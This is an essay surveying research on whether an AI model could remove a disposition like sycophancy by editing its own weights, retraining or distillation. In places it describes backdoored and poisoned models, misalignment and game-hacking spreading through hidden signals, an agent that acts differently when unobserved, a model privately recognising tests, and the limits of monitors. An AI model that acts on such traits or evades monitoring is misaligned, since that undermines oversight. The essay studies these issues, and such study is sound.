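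If this is right, our model could prepare for the edit by training on pairs of good and bad objections until it responded to them differently. It could then look for weights that served only the bad response. The training might even make the edit unnecessary, since Ma and colleagues improved both behaviors in about half of their tests by training on both goals.

Good and bad objections both depend on the model noticing the disagreement, so such training could separate only the judgment that follows.

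### Why standard benchmarks miss the damage

Most benchmarks measure capabilities by counting right answers. They can detect crude damage, such as Llama's loss of 32 points after the edit against lying. But a model that refuses harmless questions about money or corrects the villain in a story may do as well as before on an academic exam. The optimism in Fafuła's study would be even harder to detect this way, because the task had no reliably predictable right answer and the modified models did it differently but no better or worse.

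A model checking its own edit would have to choose which neighboring behaviors to test. It could repeat the search for weights on each candidate and see which ones share weights with the disposition. This comparison would have given a warning in the sycophancy case.

Checking for overlapping weights would not catch every dependence between behaviors. Orgad and colleagues searched separately for the weights behind producing, refusing, explaining and recognizing harmful content, and found that any two sets overlapped by at most about 3%. Yet zeroing the explanation weights in Qwen2.5-14B raised its harmfulness score from 0.17 to 0.51 when the researchers wrote the start of its answer. Behaviors that use different weights can still depend on each other because one part of the network may use what another part computes.

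## Can a model already edit its own weights?

In all the studies of dispositions so far, researchers designed and made the edits. The 27-billion-weight model from the first section found that its reasoning often failed to stop, and it wrote its own edit to fix this, which made it better at mathematics. That fault is easy to detect and serves no purpose. Removing a disposition such as sycophancy would probably be harder, and the experiment did not attempt it.

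### How the model edited itself

Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B about three hours with its own weights. The model first answered 256 practice problems in mathematics and received its graded answers. At each turn it could then do one of three things:

- run Python code that reads the weights and writes new values
- answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both
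- read its own hidden states on texts of its choice

The model could run code 200 times, but it could run the network only 20 times, whether to get answers or to read hidden states. The researchers blocked gradients and every form of training. The copy of the model that did the reasoning kept its original weights, so a bad edit could not impair its reasoning.

To test an edit, the model answered the same problems with and without it, using the same random seeds. If dᵢ is the change in the share of correct answers to problem i, the test reports the average of dᵢ over m problems, with a standard error of

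s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of the dᵢ. The instructions told the model to submit an edit only if it clearly reduced the failure without lowering accuracy.

In its first session, the model found that 35% of its answers had hit the limit of 16,384 tokens, although nearly all its finished answers were correct. One unfinished answer repeated the same four sentences until the limit, and the model found that its hidden states on that answer recurred every 32 tokens. It then identified the direction that separated this answer from a finished one and used the projection edit from the first section to remove half of that direction from ten matrices. The edit helped on ten looping problems but not on a broader set of thirty, so the model withdrew it.

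A second session used shorter answers, which left time for more tests. This time the model computed a direction by comparing 20 finished answers with 20 unfinished ones, then removed 5% of that direction from two matrices in layer 8. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small but statistically significant gain.

As a safeguard, Fan and colleagues then reserved some practice problems, tested the model's chosen edit on them once, and let the model decide whether to submit it. The model submitted no edit in five of the eight sessions under these rules. In three of those it had found no edit worth keeping, and in the other two the check showed a gain of only 0.2 points. The table shows the three edits it submitted. The bias is a setting in the linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text. According to the model, raising the bias makes these layers forget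 faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

| Session | Edit | Gain in the check | Gain on 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised the bias by 3 in seven layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points (not significant) |
| 2 | Subtracted five times the output along one direction in layer 63 | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | Raised the bias by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

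Most of the improvement seems to come from finishing more answers. With the edit from session 8, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, about as much as accuracy rose.

The paper says the model's accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, but the edits did not build on one another. Each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. If session 8 had come first, the later edits would have lowered accuracy. It is still an open question whether a model can edit itself, then edit the improved version, and keep improving.

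### What else did the edits change?

Fan and colleagues tested these edits only on mathematics. With the edit from session 8, 439 answers changed from wrong to right and 182 from right to wrong. Some of the 182 are due to chance, because the same model can give different answers even with the same seed. But the edit changed how every linear-attention layer handles all text, not just mathematics. If those layers do forget faster, the model might, for example, be worse at recalling details from a long document, which a mathematics test would not show.

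A second experiment gives a better measure of unintended damage. The researchers copied the model and, in the copy, overwrote eight rows of one MLP matrix in layer 30 of 64 with very large random numbers. The copy could no longer solve any problem. They told the undamaged model that some values in the copy were corrupted, but not which ones or how.

After several failed attempts, the model compared the largest weight in each matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in every other matrix. The model reduced every weight more than 15 times the typical size, in that matrix and in 19 healthy ones. The copy then solved 33.0% of 200 unseen problems, compared with 58.5% for the original model. It also answered 70.2% of 600 questions about images correctly, 83% of the original score, although the model had worked only with text.

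A narrower repair would have worked better. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0% of the problems, so changing the 19 healthy matrices as well lowered the score by 22 percentage points. The model had diagnosed widespread damage, and its tests compared the repaired copy with a broken one that solved nothing, so even a clumsy repair would look like a success.

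The experiment also shows why a planted fault is easy to remove. The numbers the model wrote in the eight rows had no correlation with the original values, but reducing the enormous values was enough to remove the fault. In a preliminary test, replacing the same rows with weaker noise lowered accuracy only from 69.8% to 66.7%, so the network could evidently do without most of what those rows contained. An edit against sycophancy, by contrast, would have to preserve any useful functions of the weights it changed.

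### Self-editing improves with scale

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to three smaller models from the same family.

| Model | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Solved nothing in any test of its edits, then withdrew them | Stayed at 0% |
| 9 billion | Fell from 47.5% to 0% | Stayed at 0% |
| 27 billion | Rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, and to 63.8% in the best later session | Rose from 0% to 33.0% |

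The smallest model described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights", and 90% of its code failed. The next two could write working code and test their edits but made poor use of the results. The 4-billion-weight model kept adding edits even though all 17 tests it ran showed that they had destroyed its ability to solve problems. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show whether it had lost any ability. It submitted an edit that turned all its answers into garbled text.

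Each smaller model had only one full session per task, so the size at which self-editing starts to work is uncertain. The 27-billion-weight model also failed in some sessions, but it detected the failures and withdrew its edits. Fan and colleagues conclude that scale mainly improves the experiments a model runs around its edit. Those experiments matter for dispositions because the damage is often less obvious than a score of zero. A model that tests its edits as carelessly as the 9-billion-weight one did could remove its sycophancy by losing the ability to answer at all.

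### Strong models editing weaker ones

The idea for this work came from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, an MIT blog post by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026). They use "weight-space programming" to mean a language model reading or writing a network's weights by reasoning about them, without a training algorithm. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to edit much smaller networks.

In the best-known experiment, Astra tried to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens, better at mathematics. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that finding the edit took 80 runs of Python code and 20.3 hours, including a service outage of nearly five hours.

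The edit removed an obstacle without adding any mathematical ability. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, cites a control experiment on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Astra could raise that model's score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Maier also notes that Astra had one attempt at each budget, and that more testing did not always help. When Astra could run the Qwen model 25 times instead of 10, its edit produced a lower score on an instruction-following test (39.9% instead of 49.0%).

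Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit is a form of steering built into the weights. For each edited matrix W, it can be written as

W′ = W + u vᵀ

If the input to the matrix is a, the output changes by (v · a)u. The edit moves the hidden state along u, and v determines how far it moves for a given input. Astra built u by comparing short synthetic texts with and without repetition. The projection edit has the same form, with v = −αWᵀu.

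Finding v does not require a language model. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, treated the search for v as a standard optimization problem and stopped the loops by changing an eighth as many weights. The computation took a few minutes, while Astra had spent about eight hours choosing v. Wang, Hsu and colleagues improved the edit further by training v.

By the same formula, a precise edit against sycophancy would need u to point away from giving in, and v · a to be large when a user objects without a reason and close to zero when the objection is good. Looping text is easy to tell from ordinary text, but the two kinds of objection may look much more alike at the layer where the edit acts, in which case no choice of v would separate them well.

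### How well do models understand weights?

Astra can also write small networks from scratch. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goworek and three colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated this work in a three-day sprint. Without running any code, Astra wrote networks that play the video game Breakout. They scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original post. Astra was not recalling a network it had seen, because its networks did just as well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, which exist nowhere else.

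These networks are programs written as weights. The original Breakout network has 20,486 weights, but only 815 are nonzero. Some of its units work out where the ball will land, and others move the paddle there. When two models translated one of Astra's networks back into Python, the programs chose the same move in all 49,189 game states the researchers tried. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with unpublished games. Its hypothesis is that the writer first finds a solution in symbols and then expresses it in weights.

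Astra did much worse when there was no simple program to write. Its networks for recognizing handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 82% for comparing each image with the average picture of each digit and 96.7% for training a network of the same size. Judging whether an objection is reasonable is probably more like recognizing digits than like following a ball, since nobody can state the complete rule.

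Written networks also have little of the entanglement that makes trained ones hard to edit. In Astra's Breakout network, each unit has a function Astra chose in advance. The ability to write such networks is therefore weak evidence that a model could change one disposition in a trained network.

Reading trained networks is a better test. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game a network had learned to play in all 12 cases. But the first layer nearly reveals the answer, because its weights form a map of where objects appear on the board. Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on new games and on Whac-A-Mole. Astra located all nine holes in Whac-A-Mole but mostly missed how the game worked, including that the player hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action.

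In one of their own experiments, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra which of two language models was sycophantic. Given only the weights, Astra failed in all four attempts, according to Maier. When it could also look at the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it picked the right model in all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight. Seeing how the models processed text apparently helped, though three pairs are too few to be sure.

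Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could find a harmful model without running it. They trained two language models with 190 million weights, one of which had learned to write gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Astra received the weights as text and had to say which model was poisoned. The result depended on how the researchers had added the poison:

- When they mixed it into the whole of training, Astra was right in 10 of 10 runs.
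- When they added it through a little extra training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10. Guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time.

The second case is closer to a disposition that appears late in training. The two models in that case differed only by small changes spread over all the weights. In the first case, the models came from separate training runs and differed much more. Astra found that some rare tokens showed signs of training in only one of those models and took them for the trigger, but they probably came from the random gibberish. Astra did not find the real trigger or describe the bad behavior in any of the runs.

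A test with character traits gave a similar result. The researchers trained four adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, to make a model talk in a certain way. Two were harmless, such as one for a gloomy but helpful assistant, and the other two made the model lie or run scams. Given one of each kind, Astra identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases, which is better than chance, but it could not describe what the adapter did. When the bad behavior depended on a trigger, Astra did no better than chance.

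In these tests Astra could not run code or the network, so a model with better tools might do more. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that fixing Qwen relied on such tools and that reading raw weights is a different technique. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that raises a score may come from search rather than understanding. Such an edit would still be useful if the search tested everything that mattered. But an editor trying to remove a disposition has little idea which side effects to test for if it does not know what else the weights do.

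The ability is also recent and improving fast. In Goworek and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly guessed when reading a network. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 named the game correctly in 28 of 29 cases but still wrote weak networks. Two months later, Astra wrote strong ones. Models still lack the precision to patch a network without severely damaging it elsewhere, according to *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of editing.

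### Adding a skill is easier than removing one

An editor can often avoid side effects if it only needs to add something. A simplified version of such an edit gives the network a new unit that changes the hidden state h by

d · max(0, g · h − b)

The direction g is the cue the unit responds to, b is a threshold, and d is what the unit adds. When g · h is below b, the unit adds exactly zero, and the network behaves as it did before the unit was added. The unit therefore acts as a gate, and its side effects are limited to inputs that open it.

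Skianis and Likas (2026) studied something close to self-editing in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They asked four strong models to write a new task into the weights of weaker ones, so that the weaker models could do it without examples in the prompt. The strong models usually measured how examples shift the hidden state at the end of the prompt, then wrote this shift into the weights. The smallest edits used MLP units that are almost always inactive and made them respond to the format of the prompt.

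The edited models did as well as models that had been given the examples or fine-tuned on them. The edits usually didn't affect how well the models predicted ordinary text. But the edited models did worse when the wording of the prompt changed, because the gate that activates the edit responds to a narrow range of inputs. When editors could test their edits on just the examples they had received, only the strongest editor still matched fine-tuning.

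Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* describes a model that keeps new facts in a separate layer, outside the main network. After 10,000 additions, the model answered 99.9% of the questions about the new facts and 97.4% of rephrased ones, and 98.2% of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model recalled at most 36.3% of the facts, and its ability to predict text was ruined.

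Neither method removes anything from the network. Both can add a new skill without changing the old weights. But sycophancy already depends on those weights, and it has no single cue that a gate could detect. A new unit could suppress it in some situations but not remove it.

### Could the same approach work on a disposition?

No model in Fan and colleagues' work or in the studies of weight-space programming edited a value or trait of its own. Fan and colleagues' model edited itself only to solve more problems, and Takehi and colleagues used a strong model on a weak one. The closest experiments asked Astra to recognize a sycophantic model or a malicious adapter, and both involved networks other than Astra.

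Much of Fan and colleagues' procedure would carry over to sycophancy. The model could compare its hidden states when it gives in to baseless objections with those when it holds firm, edit the difference and test the result. The practice set would need sound objections as well as baseless ones, and the score would have to include the model's responses to both.

The model would still face the limits that researchers met with the same kind of edit. Most of the 27-billion-weight model's edits weakened a direction found in the activations, as Nadaf's failed persona edits did. The more successful searches by Shapira and colleagues and by Orgad and colleagues used gradients to score individual weights. Fan and colleagues forbade gradients in their experiment, so a self-editing model with access to them might do better.

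A model would also need to measure small changes. In the check on reserved problems, the edits from sessions 1 and 8 each gained 2.5 points, with a standard error of 1.2. On the final test, one of them had no clear benefit and the other was the best of all the edits. The check allowed shorter answers than the final test, which may explain part of the difference. But a test of that size could easily miss a side effect of one or two points on a neighboring behavior, and a model would have many such behaviors to check.

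## Could an AI drop a disposition without editing the entangled weights?

An AI could avoid the risks of editing its weights by having a new network trained without the disposition. It could also keep its weights and block the behavior as it occurs, or, if its designers had confined the disposition to a removable part of the network, remove that part. A new network is the least likely to regain the disposition, but training one is expensive. Nearly all the evidence concerns knowledge and skills, not dispositions.

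### Training again without the source

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. In one version, the researchers discarded everything flagged. In another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% as much compute as the training.

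The filtered models did no better than chance on the removed topic when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Their general abilities showed no loss. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia text didn't change their scores, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to recover. But they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt.

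The filter takes little compute, but an existing AI would have to repeat its training. For sycophancy, repeating only the later stages might be enough, since Yao and colleagues found that the habit of backing down was largely absent before those stages. In that case, the AI could start from a copy saved after pretraining.

The training data behind a disposition would be harder to identify for removal than documents about pathogens. Those documents contain telltale words, but a habit of agreeing may come from a slight preference for agreeable answers across thousands of examples, none of which looks like flattery on its own. Removing every example of agreement would also remove the cases where the user was right.

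Filtering has worked less well on dispositions than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies in which removing toxic and harmful text sometimes made models less resistant to certain attacks. They suspect that models learn precise facts from a few documents, while a tendency such as toxicity can emerge without precise knowledge. They also suspect that a model may need to understand bad behavior to avoid it. If so, a model that had never read any flattery might still flatter people and be worse at recognizing flattery.

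### Copying the behavior into a new network

Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs, doesn't require finding the source of a trait. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed why the new network should start from random weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

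When the researchers resumed training on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it quickly. A third model, which had learned from the same outputs but started from random weights, learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. The researchers got the same result when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

The bilingual model had already learned Korean, so it could match the outputs through a small change that suppressed its Korean. The random network started without any Korean, and the outputs it copied contained none, so nothing in training pushed it to learn the language.

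In practice, a teacher that never learned the unwanted skill is usually unavailable, so Lee, Foote and colleagues suppressed the skill with ordinary unlearning methods and distilled the result into a randomly initialized network. The new networks relearned the skill much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the unlearning method produced a worse teacher. One such method left the arithmetic model with 62% accuracy on the skills it should keep and 6.8% on those it should lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a better method.

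Training a random network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They call this method UNDO. It replaces the suppressed model's weights θ with

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α determines how much of the old network to destroy. Distillation from the undamaged teacher then restores the wanted abilities. A larger α makes the removal more durable but the repair more costly. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

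The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model. UNDO with α = 0.25 made dangerous knowledge slower to return, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they repaired the model too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training.

If our model suppressed its sycophancy and served as the teacher, the new network would learn any sycophancy the teacher still showed. Suppose the teacher no longer gave in to users about facts but still overpraised their poems. If the distillation data included conversations about poems, the new network would learn to overpraise them too.

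### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can even acquire a trait that doesn't appear in the distillation data. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on these numbers, and the copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

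Misalignment passed between models in the same way. A copy of GPT-4.1 trained on numbers from a misaligned version gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time. A copy trained on the misaligned version's solutions to school math problems did so about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for controls. The researchers had kept only correct solutions with no sign of bad intent.

This normally requires the teacher and student to have started from the same weights, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ and gives it the trait. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how small weight changes affect the output. If the student imitates the teacher by reducing the squared difference between their outputs, its own weights change by

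η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is a positive step size. The inner product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at worst at right angles to its change, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the two networks start from different weights, their outputs differ for many unrelated reasons, and imitation no longer has to move the student's weights along Δ.

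The experiments fit this account. Cloud, Le and colleagues found that preferences generally didn't pass between different models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, but they reportedly share their starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly proposes that the student needs the same internal structures as the teacher to trace a pattern in the numbers back to the same bias.

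More complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, made a teacher cheat at chess by hacking the game, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. The student tried to hack 58.3% of its games, up from 10.9% before training. Another student partly learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, though its training data contained no names or French. The students always showed the trait less strongly than their teachers. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, report that sycophancy also passed between copies of GPT-2 through numbers, but they measured it with a crude test of text similarity.

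The effect may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% with an empty one. The students in *Beyond Owls* all used adapters, so their results don't show whether the effect survives full training. The calculation above doesn't depend on adapters, but it gives only the direction of the change, not its size.

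Subliminal learning is consistent with the experiment with Korean, because a random network shares no starting point with its teacher. But it makes forms of distillation that use less compute riskier. If an AI trained a copy of itself on its own outputs, the two would have exactly the same starting point, and UNDO with α = 0.25 keeps three quarters of each old weight. The teachers in the subliminal learning experiments had active traits, so it is unclear whether a trait that the teacher has suppressed would pass to the student in the same way.

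There may be a way to block the transfer without changing the starting point. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), removing the influence of a single trait direction from the training data prevented the transfer. An AI could try this for sycophancy if it could find a direction that captured the whole trait.

### Networks built with removable parts

Designers can also choose during training which part of a network will store something, and delete that part later. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking some of the weight updates that training would normally make, so an example of the unwanted behavior can change only the chosen part.

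One of their experiments removed something close to a disposition. An agent moved around a small grid with a diamond, which it was supposed to reach, and a ghost, which it was supposed to avoid. The researchers could see which one it reached in only some of the games, and the agent could tell which games those were. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid the ghost when observed and to go to a nearby ghost when unobserved.

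Gradient routing used the observed games to train two separate modules, one for reaching diamonds and one for reaching ghosts. With only the diamond module in use, the agent sought diamonds even when nobody was checking. With 5% oversight, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight. But the network was tiny and its two goals were distinct, and the method works only if the remaining module can act sensibly alone.

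Wybitul and colleagues varied entanglement with selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had developed in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Shilov's team used it to collect biology knowledge in a small part of a 254-million-weight model, then set the weights in that part to zero. The model took 350 steps to relearn biology, the same as a model trained without biology and related subjects. After redirection of activations, relearning took 50 steps. The masking made training about 5–6% less efficient.

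The method also works when some labels are missing. In a smaller model meant to lose Spanish and keep English, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled. These 144 million tokens taught the rest of the network only about as much Spanish as 965,000 tokens would teach an ordinary model. Once the designated part had begun to handle Spanish, unlabeled Spanish mostly changed that part too. This would be useful for removing a disposition, because nobody could label every example of it.

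*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several modules, one for each capability, which developers can switch on or off. Letting a module's examples also change the shared core makes the model better at that capability, but switching off the module then removes less of it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it. Their method also made language models worse at text they were supposed to stay good at, roughly in proportion to the amount of data routed.

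Most of these methods require developers to choose the target before training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to avoid this by moving dangerous knowledge in an already trained model into new, removable components. After the researchers deleted these components but before a final cleanup, the model still scored 64.3% on questions about dangerous knowledge, where guessing would give 25%. Selective gradient masking alone left the score at 68.4%. Most of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the original weights.

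Another approach is to make the whole network easier to take apart, without choosing a target. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which most weights are zero, with as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. The smallest set of connections that could do a simple programming task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability. Deleting the components involved in the task badly damaged performance on it.

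That shows the task needed those components, but it doesn't show whether other tasks need them too. In the mechanism that closes a quotation with the right mark, the four main components had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task used only nine. Some of the other connections may serve other behaviors. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train, and the researchers don't expect them to match leading models' abilities.

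Reserving part of a network for one purpose may matter more than making that part small. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained tiny networks to compress and reconstruct colors, using a few labeled examples to place red along a chosen dimension. Deleting that dimension's weights removed red but damaged cyan just as badly, because cyan also depended on it. They then built a network with one more dimension and pushed all other colors away from red's dimension. Deleting red's dimension in this network removed red and left cyan intact.

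### Leaving the weights alone

The AI could also keep all its weights and add something that counteracts the disposition. In the first of the color networks, subtracting the red direction from the activations disrupted red without affecting cyan, although deleting the weights had damaged both. A block like this is easy to reverse, but it leaves the disposition in the weights. It may also be incomplete in a large model, since Nadaf's block on a finished model removed only about a third of its misalignment.

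An AI could also do this with a detachable module. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (Konduru, 2026) separates a model into core weights θ, which stay fixed, and a small module φ that changes its behavior. Removing φ restores the original model exactly, whereas a change to θ can't be reliably undone without a saved copy. This is true almost by definition, and saving a copy is easy, but a removable module makes experiments safer. An AI could spend a week with a module meant to reduce sycophancy, then remove it if it made the AI stubborn.

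If developers had trained the sycophancy into a module in the first place, unloading that module would remove it. But our model's sycophancy is in its core weights, so a module added to suppress it would leave it there, and it would return whenever someone detached the module.

Further training can also defeat such a module. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains adapters to scramble a model's activations when it reads harmful text. It suppressed dangerous biology about as well as filtering did, but quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking kept models from using dangerous information in the prompt. The two methods worked well together, but neither method nor the combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

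### Which route comes closest to a precise removal?

The table applies the three tests from the first section to the best evidence for each route.

| Route | Does the behavior stop? | Does it stay away? | Does anything else get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on filtered data | Yes for knowledge, but results for toxicity are mixed | Resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining | No loss found in general abilities |
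| Distillation into a random network | As far as the teacher suppresses it | In the best cases, about as well as with filtered data | The student can copy the teacher's losses |
| Removable parts | Largely, in small models | Biology took as long to relearn as after strict filtering | Some loss of general performance or training efficiency |
| Run-time block or added module | Sometimes only in part | Circuit breaking failed after harmless training | Little in the color networks, but reversible in any case |

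If an AI already has a disposition, distillation looks like the most practical of the durable options. Removable parts generally have to be built in before the network learns the disposition, and filtering requires knowing which data caused it. Distillation needs only a teacher that behaves well, though training a new network of the same size could take almost as much compute as training the original.

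However, distillation improves durability more than precision. If the teacher were the edited Llama model that gave in less often but also discounted valid corrections, a student that imitated it closely would learn both habits, and the second might be as hard to reverse as the first. The AI would need to fix the teacher before copying it, for instance by training it on good and bad objections, as Ma and colleagues did. The distillation data would also need both kinds, or the student might never learn to tell them apart.

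## Would a self-editing AI have to choose between keeping a disposition and wider damage?

An AI would face this choice only if it couldn't separate the disposition from abilities it wants to keep and had no other way to remove it. That seems likely for some dispositions and some kinds of edit, but the evidence doesn't show that it's true in general. The choice is also rarely all or nothing, because an AI can make a weaker edit, test it on a copy and restore the old weights if something goes wrong.

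### The argument in four premises

The case for a forced choice rests on four claims:

1. The disposition shares structure with abilities the AI values.
2. Editing the shared structure damages those abilities.
3. The AI can't fully foresee or detect the damage.
4. No cheaper route avoids the edit.

If all four claims are true, the AI must either keep the disposition or accept an unknown amount of damage. Each claim is true only in some cases.

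### How much structure do dispositions share with abilities?

Sycophancy shares some of its weights with the ability to accept valid corrections, while harmful answers were much easier to separate from other behavior.

Some researchers now doubt that networks are as tangled as the theory of superposition implies. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of neurons with several unrelated jobs. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of cases had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The audits seem to count a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

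A companion study from the same company, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that neurons are sparse and easy to describe. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether this holds for models whose designs are secret.

Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron that detects only one thing, such as disagreement, can serve several behaviors. Neurons also start detecting related things during training. In Cammarata's example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Editing such a neuron would mostly affect related things, as the sycophancy edit did. So single-purpose neurons would make the overlap between two behaviors easier to see, but wouldn't reduce it.

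### Does editing shared structure have to do damage?

Removing a disposition often causes wider damage, but in the results on facts and sycophancy, the amount of damage depended on the editing method and the model. An AI that found one edit too damaging would therefore have a reason to look for a better one. If the disposition and another behavior depend on exactly the same signal, however, the AI would have to change how later layers use that signal.

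### Can the AI foresee the damage?

An AI would need a nearly complete account of how its network works to predict every side effect of an edit, and nobody has one for a large model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

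These decisions suggest that an AI editing itself in the near future would have to do so without fully understanding its own network. They don't show that full understanding is impossible, since Lindsey also cites urgent reasons for the change, such as the need to investigate recent misbehavior by AI systems.

A self-editing AI might have a partial way to read what its activations represent. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which pushes the descriptions to carry real information. Used on Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model took a situation to be a test without saying so.

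Such a tool could help our model see why an edited copy gave in to a user. But it describes activations on particular inputs, so our model would still have to choose inputs that revealed the damage. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on similar tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defense.

Another approach is to compare two versions of a network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. A self-editing AI would have both versions of itself and could make the same comparison. But Shone and Dunlap were looking for behaviors that training had added, and the AI would also need to find abilities that its edit had weakened, which may show up less clearly.

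### How much can testing rule out?

Without a full account of the network, the AI has to rely partly on tests. Suppose our model edits a copy and tests it on 490 valid corrections, the number of unseen problems in Fan and colleagues' final test of self-editing. Even if the copy accepts every one, its true failure rate could be above zero, because a rare failure might not have come up.

If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

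(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 490 trials, the limit is about 0.6%, or up to 6,000 failures in a million such conversations. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the copy would have to pass about three million trials without a failure.

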